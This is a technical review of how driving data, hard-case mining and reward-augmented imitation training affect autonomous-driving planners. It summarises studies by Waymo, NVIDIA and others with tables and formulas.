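The team also had the models drive in 100 scenes rebuilt from recordings. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that by then the remaining path errors were too small to matter in most scenes, so further safety gains depend more on which situations the data cover. Because the test used only 100 scenes, it is uncertain exactly where the gains began to slow.

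NVIDIA's results are more discouraging. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues trained a small camera-based model on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, doubling the amount each time. They fitted a power law with a floor, a level of error that no amount of data would remove. They estimated that reducing the error at the end of the planned path by 1 percent from its level at 8,192 hours would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent reduction would take 29,000, and a 5 percent reduction would take 273,000. Their fitted numbers imply that even unlimited data would reduce it by less than 7 percent.

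Much of that floor came from the model. When Naumann and colleagues replaced its image-processing network with one about twice as large, it reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of driving, 63 percent less than before. For lane changes, it needed 78 percent less. A developer who looked only at the first curve could have paid for years of driving to get an improvement that a larger network would have provided without more data.

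In simulation, the average distance NVIDIA's models drove before leaving the road levelled off at around 1 kilometre with 256 hours of training data. Using larger models or altering the training images to resemble the simulator's did not remove the plateau. The researchers attribute it partly to compounding errors. The test used only two highway scenes with little traffic, so it mostly measured lane-keeping.

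Waymo provides the best evidence that scale improves driving itself. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of manual driving, about 15 times Li Auto's total. Their models predicted the movements of eight road users at once, and the team then adapted the models to plan the Waymo car's movements along a given route. In 30-second simulations where some of the other road users reacted to the car, the number of failed scenes kept falling as the team used more computing power for training.

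That computing power went into larger models as well as more data. For every tenfold increase, the best use was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples, so the result can't isolate the value of data. A scene counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so fewer failures could partly mean closer imitation of human pace. The curve flattened towards a constant here too, and Baniodeh and colleagues did not report results for rare situations separately.

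The studies differ in too many ways to establish why Waymo's models kept improving. One likely reason is that Waymo's models received lists of detected objects, traffic lights and road lines, while NVIDIA's received artificial camera images in the simulator, which they could misinterpret.

### Buying more of what fails

Zheng and colleagues also tested targeted collection. They chose two scenario types that their model handled poorly and increased the examples of each while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. Going by their labels, one type involved changing lanes for a side road, and the other involved joining a main road from a side road.

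| Scenario type | Examples | Path error | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change for a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | −9.7% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | −32.9% |
| Side road to main road | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | −16.9% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | −22.8% |

The paper describes the two steps as doubling and quadrupling, but the first increased one type by 45 percent and the other by 131 percent. The second brought the totals to about 4.4 and 4.0 times the original numbers. Calculated from the listed errors, the last reduction is 24.6 percent, slightly larger than reported.

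Per doubling of the data, these gains are only slightly better than the general ones. Fitting a power law to the first and last rows gives exponents of about −0.27 and −0.20, against −0.188 for the dataset as a whole. Targeting is worthwhile because doubling a small set takes few new examples. Cutting the second type's error by a quarter took 1,926 extra examples, while the same cut on the general curve would take about 7 million extra demonstrations of all kinds.

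That saving depends on being able to find the examples. The second type made up about one in 3,000 of the original demonstrations, so collecting 1,926 more by ordinary driving would mean recording about 6 million demonstrations. A developer can avoid this by searching recordings it already owns or by sending cars to the same slip road every day, but it can't schedule events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car.

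The experiment covered two types and measured only path error at recorded positions. The reported results don't show whether performance got worse on the types that lost examples, although the extra clips replaced less than 1 percent of the total.

*Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (Das, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2026) supports the result on different data. The team adapted one of NVIDIA's open driving models, built for cars, to heavy trucks driving near roadworks and accidents. With the same number of training scenarios, from 2 to 200, training on recordings of such scenes gave 19 to 26 percent lower path error than training on general truck driving. Training on all 229 targeted scenarios gave an average error of 1.17 metres over 6.4 seconds, compared with 1.29 metres for all 14,891 general ones.

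The comparison slightly favours the targeted set, because both models trained for the same number of steps and the general one saw each of its scenarios far less often. General data also did better on one measure. When each model proposed 16 paths, the one closest to the human's had an average error of 0.66 metres with general data and 0.70 with targeted data. A model trained on a narrow set may therefore offer fewer good alternatives to a truck whose safety software chooses among several proposals. Das and colleagues tested on only 26 scenarios, all open-loop.

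These results fit with an earlier Waymo finding that a tenth of its data did as well as all of it.

### What broad data can teach

Targeted data collection addresses only failures that somebody has already identified. The main argument for broad data is that a policy may learn to combine familiar elements in situations it has never seen, which is called combinatorial generalisation. Human drivers seem to be able to do this, since most get through their first emergency with what Liu and Feng estimate is less than 100 hours of training.

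Zheng and colleagues tested whether more data helps with situations missing from training by removing two scenario types: steering around an obstacle at highway speed, and waiting to turn. The other 21 types included fast driving, slow manoeuvres around obstacles, turns and queues at red lights. With 50,000 demonstrations, the model's path error was clearly higher on the missing types than on similar types it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap closed, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on some familiar types.

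This is good evidence that scale helps a policy recombine what it has learned, at least when that is close to the new situation. A policy could plausibly learn about parked vans, pedestrians and hard braking separately and then combine them. But the test was open-loop, and neither missing type required a split-second reaction.

A closed-loop result also favours broad data. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an earlier NVIDIA model, in simulated roadworks, complex junctions and encounters with cyclists and unusual vehicles. The model collided in 58.8 percent of the scenes. After further training on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories, it collided in 11.1 percent. It had no collisions after the team added clips of rare events to the training data.

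Most of the improvement thus came from data not selected for difficulty. But judging by the percentages, the test had only about 18 scenes, so adding the rare clips eliminated just two collisions, which could easily be luck. The first step may also have taught the model as much about the cameras and roads in the test as about driving.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that more data will help. Jeon, Kim and colleagues trained behaviour-cloning policies on up to about 90,000 recorded scenes and tested them in simulation. The policies' results improved up to about 20,000 scenes and then levelled off. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the network's internal values to identify where it expected nearby vehicles to be one to four seconds later.

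With more recordings of the same mix of driving, the policies got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they were still too late to identify the vehicle that posed the danger. When Jeon and colleagues replaced a wrong internal prediction with the correct one, the plan usually became safer, so the policies could plan around a danger once they had identified it. These were fairly simple models, and the scenes excluded traffic lights, so the gains from more data may level off later in a commercial system.

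Broad data may also be easier to collect than its mileage suggests, because a car records other drivers as well as its own. When Waymo's researchers left their own car's movements out of training, the models still learned to predict how that car would move. Ten miles of observing other road users helped as much as two to three miles of the car's own driving. Waymo's own cars recorded all of these observations, and footage from other vehicles might help less.

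Li Auto has argued both sides of whether more driving data will help. 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches* reports that in July 2025 its head of autonomous driving, Lang Xianpeng, said progress now depended more on fast simulation than on the quantity of real data. By December, Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder's Criticism of VLA Model* (2025) reported that Lang called large-scale real-world data the decisive factor. The two positions are compatible, because Li Auto builds its simulated scenes from road recordings, but they also suit the company because it has more than a million cars to collect those recordings.

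### A rule for spending the next hour

The most useful basis for a decision rule is a method called MOSAIC. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide the available clips into groups, run small training trials on each, and fit a curve to the improvement:

$$\Delta U_i(n)=a_i\left(1-e^{-n/\tau_i}\right)$$

$\Delta U_i(n)$ is the gain in the driving score from adding $n$ clips from group $i$. This gain is at most $a_i$, and it reaches 63 percent of $a_i$ after $\tau_i$ clips. The method repeatedly takes the next clip from the group with the largest predicted gain.

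Suppose targeted clips can add up to 4 points with $\tau=500$, and broad clips up to 6 points with $\tau=3{,}000$. The first targeted clip adds 0.008 points and the first broad clip adds 0.002. If both kinds cost the same, the developer should buy only targeted clips until the next one would add just 0.002 points, which happens after about 690 clips, and then buy both. If a targeted clip costs four times as much to find, the first clip of each kind adds the same amount per dollar. MOSAIC measures gains per clip without accounting for cost, so a buyer has to divide each gain by the clip's price.

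In one experiment, Dimlioglu and colleagues grouped clips by city and matched the performance of random selection with over 80 percent fewer clips. Clips from Boston and Singapore helped first, and clips from Pittsburgh helped later. Simpler rules did worse. With 4,000 clips, choosing those the model was least certain about scored 73.5, while random selection scored 80.4. In a second dataset, choosing only the lowest-scoring clips worked well up to about 800, then fell behind.

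MOSAIC has two weaknesses for this purpose. It assumes that groups don't help one another, which combinatorial generalisation contradicts. And it was tuned to a score for plans made at or near recorded positions, so a developer worried about crashes should fit the curves to closed-loop failures instead. With those changes, the rule is:

1. Rule out growing errors first, by checking the policy's plan at the recorded positions before the failure. More recordings of good driving are unlikely to cure them.
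2. Retrain on a quarter and a half of the existing data, and plot failures in the weak situation against the amount. An average over all driving will hide the answer, since more than 90 percent of NVIDIA's data was lane-keeping.
3. Retrain a larger model on the same data. If failures drop, pay for the larger model first, provided it can run fast enough in the car.
4. Buy two small batches at equal cost, one targeted and one broad. Spend the next batch where failures fell more, and refit the curves each time.

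When the failures have no common pattern, or nobody can search for them, broad collection is the sensible default.

More driving data has probably stopped helping when path error keeps falling but the car fails just as often in closed-loop tests, as happened with NVIDIA's models beyond 256 hours. The same is true if the gain from a new batch is no larger than the difference between two copies of the model trained from different random starts. A gain smaller than forecast is weaker evidence, because forecasts tend to be optimistic. NVIDIA's curve predicted that 4,793 hours of data would be enough to reach an error level that actually required 8,192 hours. But if the shortfall grows with each new batch, the curve is flattening sooner than expected, and the developer should refit it before buying more data.

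## Finding failure-prone cases in the training data and giving them more weight

The cheapest place for a developer to look for difficult cases is in the recordings it already owns, but most of those show nothing difficult. For *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of Waymo's driving logs. In about half of the segments, only Waymo's own car moved. In another quarter, the other road users were not necessarily near enough to affect it. The team trained a model to find the difficult segments and then trained a planner on those more often, which reduced collisions in simulation by about 15 percent. Training on difficult segments alone made the planner worse at easy driving.

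### Ways to search the recordings

The simplest method is to write numerical rules for what counts as difficult, such as a short time to collision or a hard swerve, and have a program tag every segment that matches. This takes little work once software has tracked all the vehicles in the logs. In *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the scenario types in about 20 million scenarios from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, and found that simple types dominate. They then used rules to pick out other vehicles that were changing lanes, crossing junctions or close to a collision, and trained their planner to copy those vehicles as well.

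A rule can find only the kinds of difficulty its author thought of, and it measures how a scene looks, which may have little to do with what the planner still has to learn. Li, Li and Chen (2026), in *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, scored 5,148 nuPlan scenarios on six features, including the smallest distance to another vehicle and the number of conflicting paths, and gave the highest scorers up to three times the normal weight. The planner's average path error was 1.82 metres, against 1.77 metres with equal weights, a difference well within the noise. One high-scoring scene was full of nearby vehicles, but they were all moving predictably in parallel lanes, while a low-scoring scene had hardly any traffic but involved a turn that the planner had not yet learned.

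Training loss, the error computed for every example during training, can help find failure-prone cases without extra computation or a definition of danger. But it is also high when the recording is noisy or the human did something unpredictable, and it can be low when the policy passes a pedestrian slightly too close. Li and colleagues tried a schedule that started with low-loss examples and gradually added harder ones. Two of three training runs ended with an error of about 1.73 metres, and the third with 2.56 metres. Because the schedule began with easy examples, these results are only weak evidence about favouring hard ones.

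Comparing gradients worked better. A scenario scored high if adjusting the network to fit it would also reduce the error on driving kept out of training. Weighting scenarios by this score gave an average error of 1.70 metres and beat the hand-made score in all three runs, but three runs were too few to show a difference from equal weights. Scoring took 46 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, scoring the 5 million segments in Waymo's study would take about a month.

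Another approach is to train several models and look for moments when they disagree. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, trained five small behaviour-cloning models, each on a different 80 percent of the data, and scored every moment by how much their proposed actions varied. When a planner's training sampled high-scoring moments more often, the planner collided in 5.5 percent of simulated scenarios, compared with 16.0 percent under equal sampling. The collision rate was 8.0 percent with weighting by hand-written rules, and 6.5 percent with weighting that favoured statistically rare human actions, such as hard braking.

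Rules halved collisions in one study but did not improve path error in the other. These results are compatible because path error is averaged over all driving, so a rule that favours dangerous moments should affect collisions first.

Models trained on the same logs can make the same mistake, which disagreement between them won't reveal. A single model's uncertainty is an even worse guide to failure-prone cases. In tests by Dimlioglu and colleagues, selecting cases by it did worse than selecting them at random.

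The most direct method is to run the planner on every segment and keep the ones it fails on. *FactorDrive* (2026) ran its current model on the full training set and kept for further training the samples on which the model planned badly. Nearly half of the samples kept from the NAVSIM benchmark had a score of zero. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) ran its model several times on each sample and kept those with consistently low scores, classified as difficult, and those with widely varying scores, classified as ambiguous. This cut 85,000 samples to 24,000. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) ranks cases by combining the planner's results with its uncertainty and keeps the highest-ranking ones.

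NAVSIM misses many failures that develop only after the car has been driving itself for a while. Full simulation would catch more of them, but one pass through Waymo's data would require 14,000 hours of simulated driving. The results would go out of date when the planner changed and might not apply to other planners. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) explains how researchers built Test14-hard, a widely used set of difficult nuPlan scenarios. They ran one rule-based planner on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type on which it scored worst. The set therefore contains scenarios that were hard for that planner, and a learned planner may have different weaknesses.

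Developers can also search driving logs in plain language, which *SMc2f* (2026) describes as rapidly replacing hand-built queries. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tested this with 10,000 descriptions of traffic situations and 1,000 driving logs. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, did poorly without adaptation, especially when a description combined several conditions or depended on movement. It worked better to have a language model write a short program from building blocks such as "turning" and "changing lanes", then run the program on the tracked vehicles. However, the language models often reversed relationships in these programs, so a search for bicycles in front of cars would find cars in front of bicycles.

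*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026), a later entry in a contest based on this task, lists other difficulties. "Passing" and "overtaking" can imply different conditions, the tracking software loses vehicles or confuses them, and some events are visible only in the images. Its system therefore runs each program on real logs and uses the output to fix systematic errors.

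A vision-language model can also grade clips without a specific query. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate clips from 1 to 10, counting an unusual element only if it made the recorded car brake, swerve, wait or otherwise change its behaviour. This removes harmless oddities, but it could also remove clips in which the driver should have reacted and didn't. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) ranks scenes by how rarely their elements appear in written descriptions, and people then check the results. The scenes this method finds are rare but not necessarily hard.

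| Method | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | An engineer's time | Anything the engineer didn't think of |
| Training loss | None beyond training | Small errors with serious consequences |
| Disagreement between models | Training several models | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Running the planner on every segment | A full pass for each new version | Weaknesses of other or later planners |
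| Learned difficulty score | A large stock of simulated failures; cheap to use afterwards | Kinds of failure missing from that stock |
| Language search | Running a large model, or having reliable vehicle tracks | Hazards that nobody asks for or that the tracks and images don't show |

### Waymo's difficulty model

A learned difficulty score predicts the outcome of a simulation, so most simulations don't have to be run. Waymo usually has several planners in development at once. It regularly tests them on recorded segments in simulation, and engineers look into the runs that go wrong. Bronstein and colleagues used these results as training labels, so they didn't have to run new simulations.

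First, a program draws two overhead pictures of each 10-second segment, one with the path of Waymo's car and the other with the road layout and everyone else's paths. An image network then converts each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network learns without safety labels, by training to tell whether two pictures come from the same segment. To do this well, it has to produce embeddings that capture how a car's path fits the road and traffic around it.

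A segment is labeled positive if a development planner caused a collision or near miss while driving it in simulation, and negative if it didn't. Collisions that were another road user's fault don't count. A second, smaller network learns to predict the label from the embedding. The labels come from several planners in different regions, and the input doesn't identify the planner, so the network has to learn what makes a segment difficult for planners in general.

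This network was trained on 5,600 positives and 80,000 negatives. Failures in simulation are so rare that the team had to discard nearly all the negatives to get this mixture. As a result, the scores run from 0 to 1 but aren't calibrated probabilities. If the true rate were 1 failure in 10,000 runs, for example, the mixture would raise the odds of failure from about 0.0001 to 0.07, or about 700 times. A segment with a score of 0.5 would then have about a 1 in 700 chance of failure. The researchers left the scores uncalibrated because correcting for such a low rate is numerically unstable. The lack of calibration doesn't affect the ranking of segments.

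They then scored the more than 5 million segments in the new planner's training data and divided them into ten equal buckets by score. The average score was 0.013 in the easiest bucket and 0.573 in the hardest. The dataset doesn't fit in memory, and its storage format doesn't allow quick access to individual segments. With the buckets, the computer only has to choose one and take the next segment from it.

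In the final step, the scores were used for a new planner. None of the labels came from this planner, and the recordings used to train the scoring model were more than six months older than the planner's training data. The planner was trained partly by behaviour cloning and partly by adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to distinguish the planner's simulated driving from human driving while the planner learns to make its driving harder to distinguish.

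The scores predicted this planner's failures well. Its collision rate rose clearly from the easy buckets to the hard ones. The labels covered only collisions and near misses, but the planner's rates of leaving the road and leaving the route also rose, though less strongly. This suggests the model had learned something about the segments themselves. But the old and new planners came from the same company and may have shared some weaknesses, so the scores might predict another developer's failures less well.

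### Why false alarms matter less in training

An illustrative calculation shows what a score like this is good for. Suppose a planner would fail on 1 in 10,000 segments. A threshold on the score flags 90 percent of those failures, but also 1 percent of all other segments. In a million segments, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner would fail | 90 | 10 | 100 |
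| Planner would not fail | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Real failures make up 0.9 percent of the flagged segments and 0.01 percent of the data as a whole, so they are about 90 times as common among the flagged segments.

This is a poor result for human review, because someone who spent a minute on each flagged segment would need 168 hours to check them all and would find about one real failure every two hours.

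A false alarm is still a segment of real driving that the planner can train on. If flagged segments get ten times the usual weight, their share of the training draws rises from 1 to 9 percent, and the planner trains on the real failures about eight times as often. The other segments are drawn only about 8 percent less often.

Human review needs a much stricter filter. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of rare driving situations. Waymo used rules and vision-language models to search 6.39 million miles of driving and select 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Reviewers accepted 30 percent of that, leaving about 0.03 percent of the original mileage. To reach 30 percent in the example above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000. Waymo also had an easier task, because it was looking for situations that people would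 recognize as unusual rather than for the failures of a particular planner. The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how many such situations the search missed.

### Three ways to draw from the buckets

Bronstein and colleagues compared three sampling schemes. The simplest draws only from the hardest bucket.

The uniform-score scheme weights each bucket by the range of scores it covers, so that every part of the scale is sampled roughly equally. The hardest bucket covers scores from 0.407 to 0.939, a range of 0.532. The ranges of all ten buckets add up to 0.939, so the hardest bucket supplies about 57 percent of the draws, while the easiest supplies 2 percent.

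The geometric schedule starts with equal weights and gradually shifts towards hard segments. After $t$ training steps, the weight of bucket $k$ is

$$q_k(t)=(1-m_k)\,\alpha^{t}+m_k,\qquad \alpha=0.999975$$

where $m_k$ is the average difficulty score in the bucket. At the start, $\alpha^t$ is 1, so every bucket has a weight of 1 and supplies 10 percent of the draws. As $\alpha^t$ shrinks, each weight approaches the bucket's average score. For the hardest bucket this is 0.573 out of a total of 1.613, or about 36 percent of the draws. The bucket's share is 16 percent after 40,000 steps, 26 percent after 100,000 and 34 percent at the end of training, after 200,000.

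The uniform-score scheme and the geometric schedule both depend on the size of the scores as well as their order, so the lack of calibration matters. If the researchers had corrected the scores for the 700-fold inflation in the earlier illustration, the hardest bucket would have ended the geometric schedule with at least half of the draws. The 36 percent figure depends partly on how many negatives they discarded, so other developers shouldn't treat it as a recommended setting.

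Each scheme used a tenth of the available data. The team trained ten copies of every planner from different random starts and tested them in simulation on 20,000 segments of ordinary driving. In the results below, progress is the distance the planner covered along the route as a percentage of the human driver's.

| Training data | Hardest bucket's share of draws | Collisions | Left the road | Left the route | Any of these failures | Progress |
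|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 10% | 1.46% | 0.73% | 1.38% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 10% | 1.50% | 0.67% | 1.34% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 0% | 4.15% | 0.98% | 1.14% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 100% | 1.23% | 0.74% | 1.33% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Uniform-score scheme | 57% | 1.17% | 0.75% | 1.35% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Geometric schedule | 10%, rising towards 36% | 1.25% | 0.74% | 1.19% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

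The planner trained on the random tenth did as well as the one trained on all the data, so the other nine tenths added no measurable benefit for this planner. The planner trained on the easiest tenth collided almost three times as often, although it left its route least. Bronstein and colleagues think this is because the easiest segments are mostly simple roads with no other traffic, where a planner learns little beyond following a route.

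The geometric schedule had the lowest overall failure rate in the table. Its collision rate was 0.21 percentage points lower than that of training on all the data, about twice the standard error of the difference, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The team also tried adjusting the weights during training, every 1,000 steps giving more weight to buckets in which the planner's recent loss was high. With a strong setting, the hardest bucket soon supplied at least 75 percent of the draws. This confirmed that the difficulty score could predict where a new planner would struggle. One version reached a collision rate of 1.06 percent, the lowest in the study.

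A second version drew segments by the same rule but reduced the loss on oversampled segments to cancel their extra weight. Its collision rate was 1.99 percent, worse than with a random tenth of the data. Drawing hard segments more often therefore improved the planner only when those segments also counted for more in the training objective.

### The cost of overweighting hard cases

The planner trained only on the hardest tenth of the data had fewer collisions overall but was worse at easy driving. On the easiest test segments, and on those between the 30th and 40th percentiles of difficulty, it did no better on any measure than the planner trained on a random tenth. It was particularly bad at staying on the road and on its route. Easy segments make up most of real driving, so even a small decline there can cancel out a large gain in rare cases.

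Training on only the hardest 1 percent was worse still, with an overall failure rate of 3.66 percent, though that planner also had much less data. Training on the hardest and easiest tenths together gave a failure rate of 2.94 percent, about the same as the geometric schedule. This was twice as much data as the hardest tenth alone, but the result suggests that the planner mainly needed some ordinary driving added back to its training data.

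Li and colleagues found a larger effect in their gradient experiment. Giving high-scoring scenarios up to three times the weight slightly reduced the average path error, but training on only the top 20 percent more than doubled it, to 3.69 metres. Some of the damage may have come from having less data. They describe how concentrated a set of weights is with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

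If all the weights $w_i$ are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the full number of examples. With their mild weighting, it was 82 percent of that number. Applied to Waymo's ten buckets, the formula gives 48 percent for the final weights of the geometric schedule, 28 percent for the uniform-score scheme and 10 percent for the hardest bucket alone. By this measure, Waymo's weighting was already quite aggressive when it worked.

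Overweighting hard cases may also make a car too cautious. The main tests used log replay, so Bronstein and colleagues ran another test in which some of the other vehicles reacted to the planner. In these scenes, where traffic was heavier than average, the uniform-score planner collided in 1.16 percent of segments and the random-tenth planner in 1.47 percent. But the uniform-score planner covered only 75.5 percent of the human driver's distance, while the random-tenth planner covered 84.6 percent. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Some of the safety gain may have come from covering less distance, which would annoy passengers and could cause problems for traffic behind.

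One way to limit the damage is to train on everything first and use the hard cases only in post-training, as *FactorDrive* does. A model can still forget ordinary driving while it trains on the hard cases.

### What the difficulty score misses

Waymo's labels cover only collisions and near misses. A planner that runs a red light at an empty junction gets the same label as one that stops. The labels also ignore severity, so scraping a parked car at walking pace counts as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Bronstein and colleagues suggest adding labels for traffic-law violations, poor progress and discomfort, and accounting for the severity of each outcome. A developer using several kinds of label would also have to decide how much weight to give a traffic violation relative to a near miss.

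The pictures that the scoring model receives contain only what Waymo's perception software detected. If the software missed a pedestrian, she doesn't appear, and the segment may look like an empty street. Unusual hazards, such as the flock of birds on the road in *WOD-E2E*, can also be hard to represent as a set of tracked objects with paths.

The score is also unlikely to flag a hazard on which no existing planner has failed. If every development planner handles a certain kind of roadworks well, the scoring model will rate such roadworks as easy. A new planner with a different design might still fail there, and the sampling scheme would give it fewer of the examples it needs. Keeping some weight on every bucket partly protects against this, as does retraining the scoring model on the new planner's own failures once there are enough of them.

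Some hazards are not in the recordings. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a method for altering recorded scenes so that another vehicle behaves dangerously. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the altered scenes than on the originals. Nearly all the additional failures were collisions in which the planner was at fault, mostly after the other vehicle crossed its path or braked in front of it. A search of the logs can therefore miss an ordinary recording of following another car, even though the planner might fail if that car braked hard.

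### Whether the result has held up

Later work supports the finding that favouring hard cases reduces collisions in simulation. In Guillen-Perez's experiments, all six weighting schemes beat equal sampling. The improvement is probably a little smaller than in the headline figures, because a fairer baseline, which used equal sampling but had the same additional imitation term as the weighted planners, had a collision rate of 14.0 percent instead of 16.0. Unlike Waymo's study, this one used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards but only on recorded driving.

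Guillen-Perez also compared weighting single moments with weighting whole scenarios. Weighting single moments led to fewer collisions for every type of score. When the score was based on disagreement between models, the collision rate was 5.5 percent with single moments and 8.5 percent with whole scenarios. Waymo's score applies to whole 10-second segments, so a finer score might have worked better. But weighting whole scenarios using hand-written rules increased the planner's average progress from 27.5 to 40.7 metres.

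A policy can learn more from moderately hard cases than from the hardest ones. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing scenarios for reward-based training in simulation. One gave each scenario the score $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of cars in it that reach their goals. This score is highest, at 0.25, when half the cars succeed. It is close to zero when nearly all succeed, and also when nearly all fail, since the policy has little to learn from a scenario far beyond its ability.

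With 1,000 training scenarios, the adaptive methods reached 99 percent success on new scenarios a billion simulated steps earlier than equal sampling and took 77 percent less time. This shows faster learning, but not necessarily a safer final planner. Simple rules, such as favouring fast traffic, mostly did worse. Favouring dense traffic matched the adaptive methods only with 80,000 scenarios. Koprulu and colleagues also had to spread the sampling more widely as the dataset grew, which fits with Waymo's experience of concentrating too heavily on the hardest bucket.

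Waymo's finding that a random tenth of the data is enough has held up less well as a general rule. In the company's 2025 scaling study, planners kept improving as researchers increased both model size and the amount of data. The 2022 planner may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from more data on ordinary driving.

Later work gives the least support to the idea that difficulty scores transfer to an unfamiliar planner. None of the newer studies described here trained a difficulty score on one group of planners and then used it for another. Most measured difficulty with the current model or with models trained for the purpose, which takes more computing but avoids relying on transfer. A developer that wants to reuse old scores can check them with little computing by running the new planner on a few thousand segments from each bucket. If the new planner's failure rate doesn't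 rise with the score, the scores are out of date.

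## Adding rewards and simulated practice where demonstrations are scarce

Giving difficult recordings more weight only works if there are enough of them, and each one shows a single driver's response. If the driver braked for a pedestrian, the recording doesn't show whether the car would have hit her had it braked half a second later. A reward can score any action the policy tries, including ones no driver recorded. In simulation, the policy can encounter the same pedestrian a thousand times, make different mistakes and get a different score for each. This addresses both growing errors and the missing penalty for harm.

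In three studies, adding a reward to imitation training cut simulated collisions and similar failures in difficult scenes by about 40 to 60 percent. Some of the policies made less progress than a human driver, and all learned in simulators that model some consequences incorrectly.

### Waymo's combined objective

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, described BC-SAC, a method from Waymo and Google that trains one policy on both signals:

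$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reinforcement learning objective, with $R$ as the reward, and the second is the behaviour-cloning objective, averaged over the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of imitation relative to reward. Both terms guide the policy in situations like those in the recordings, but only the reward guides it once the car has drifted somewhere no human driver went.

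The reward is the sum of two penalties, with distances in metres:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d_c-1,\;0),\qquad R_{\text{off-road}}=\text{clip}(-1-d_e,\;-2,\;0)$$

Here $d_c$ is the distance to the nearest vehicle, and $d_e$ is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second penalty between −2 and 0. A car 40 centimetres from another vehicle gets −0.6 at each step, and a car touching one gets −1. A car at least a metre inside the road edge gets no penalty, and a car on the edge gets −1. These graded penalties led to fewer failures than a flat penalty of 1 for each failure, probably because they begin before a failure occurs.

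The reward doesn't cover progress, comfort or traffic law. Its maximum is zero, so a car parked well away from everything gets the highest possible reward. Lu and colleagues deliberately left progress, comfort and traffic law to imitation, because nobody knows how to write a complete formula for good driving.

A second network, called a critic, learns to predict the total future reward of each action, and the policy learns to choose actions with high predicted reward. The team alternated between the two objectives, making eight reward updates for every imitation update. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.92. If a simulation step lasts a fifteenth of a second, as in the recordings, a penalty one second ahead counts for 29 percent of its full value, and one three seconds ahead for 2 percent. The policy therefore learns from the reward mainly how to escape danger that is already close.

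### Results by difficulty

The full training set had 6.4 million segments from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The team also trained on about 400,000 segments from the hardest tenth of a separate set, as ranked by Waymo's difficulty score. This generally gave better results. The strongest imitation baseline was MGAIL, which also practises in simulation but is rewarded only for resembling human driving. The table gives failure rates after training on the hardest tenth. A failure is any collision or departure from the road, and progress is distance along the route relative to the human driver.

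| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unselected set | Progress, unselected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the 1,200 segments in the hardest 1 percent, BC-SAC failed 38 percent less often than MGAIL. Their failure rates correspond to about 31 and 51 failures, respectively. This gap is much larger than the variation between the three training runs of each method. On the unselected set, MGAIL's small advantage in failure rate is within that variation, but its advantage in progress exceeds it.

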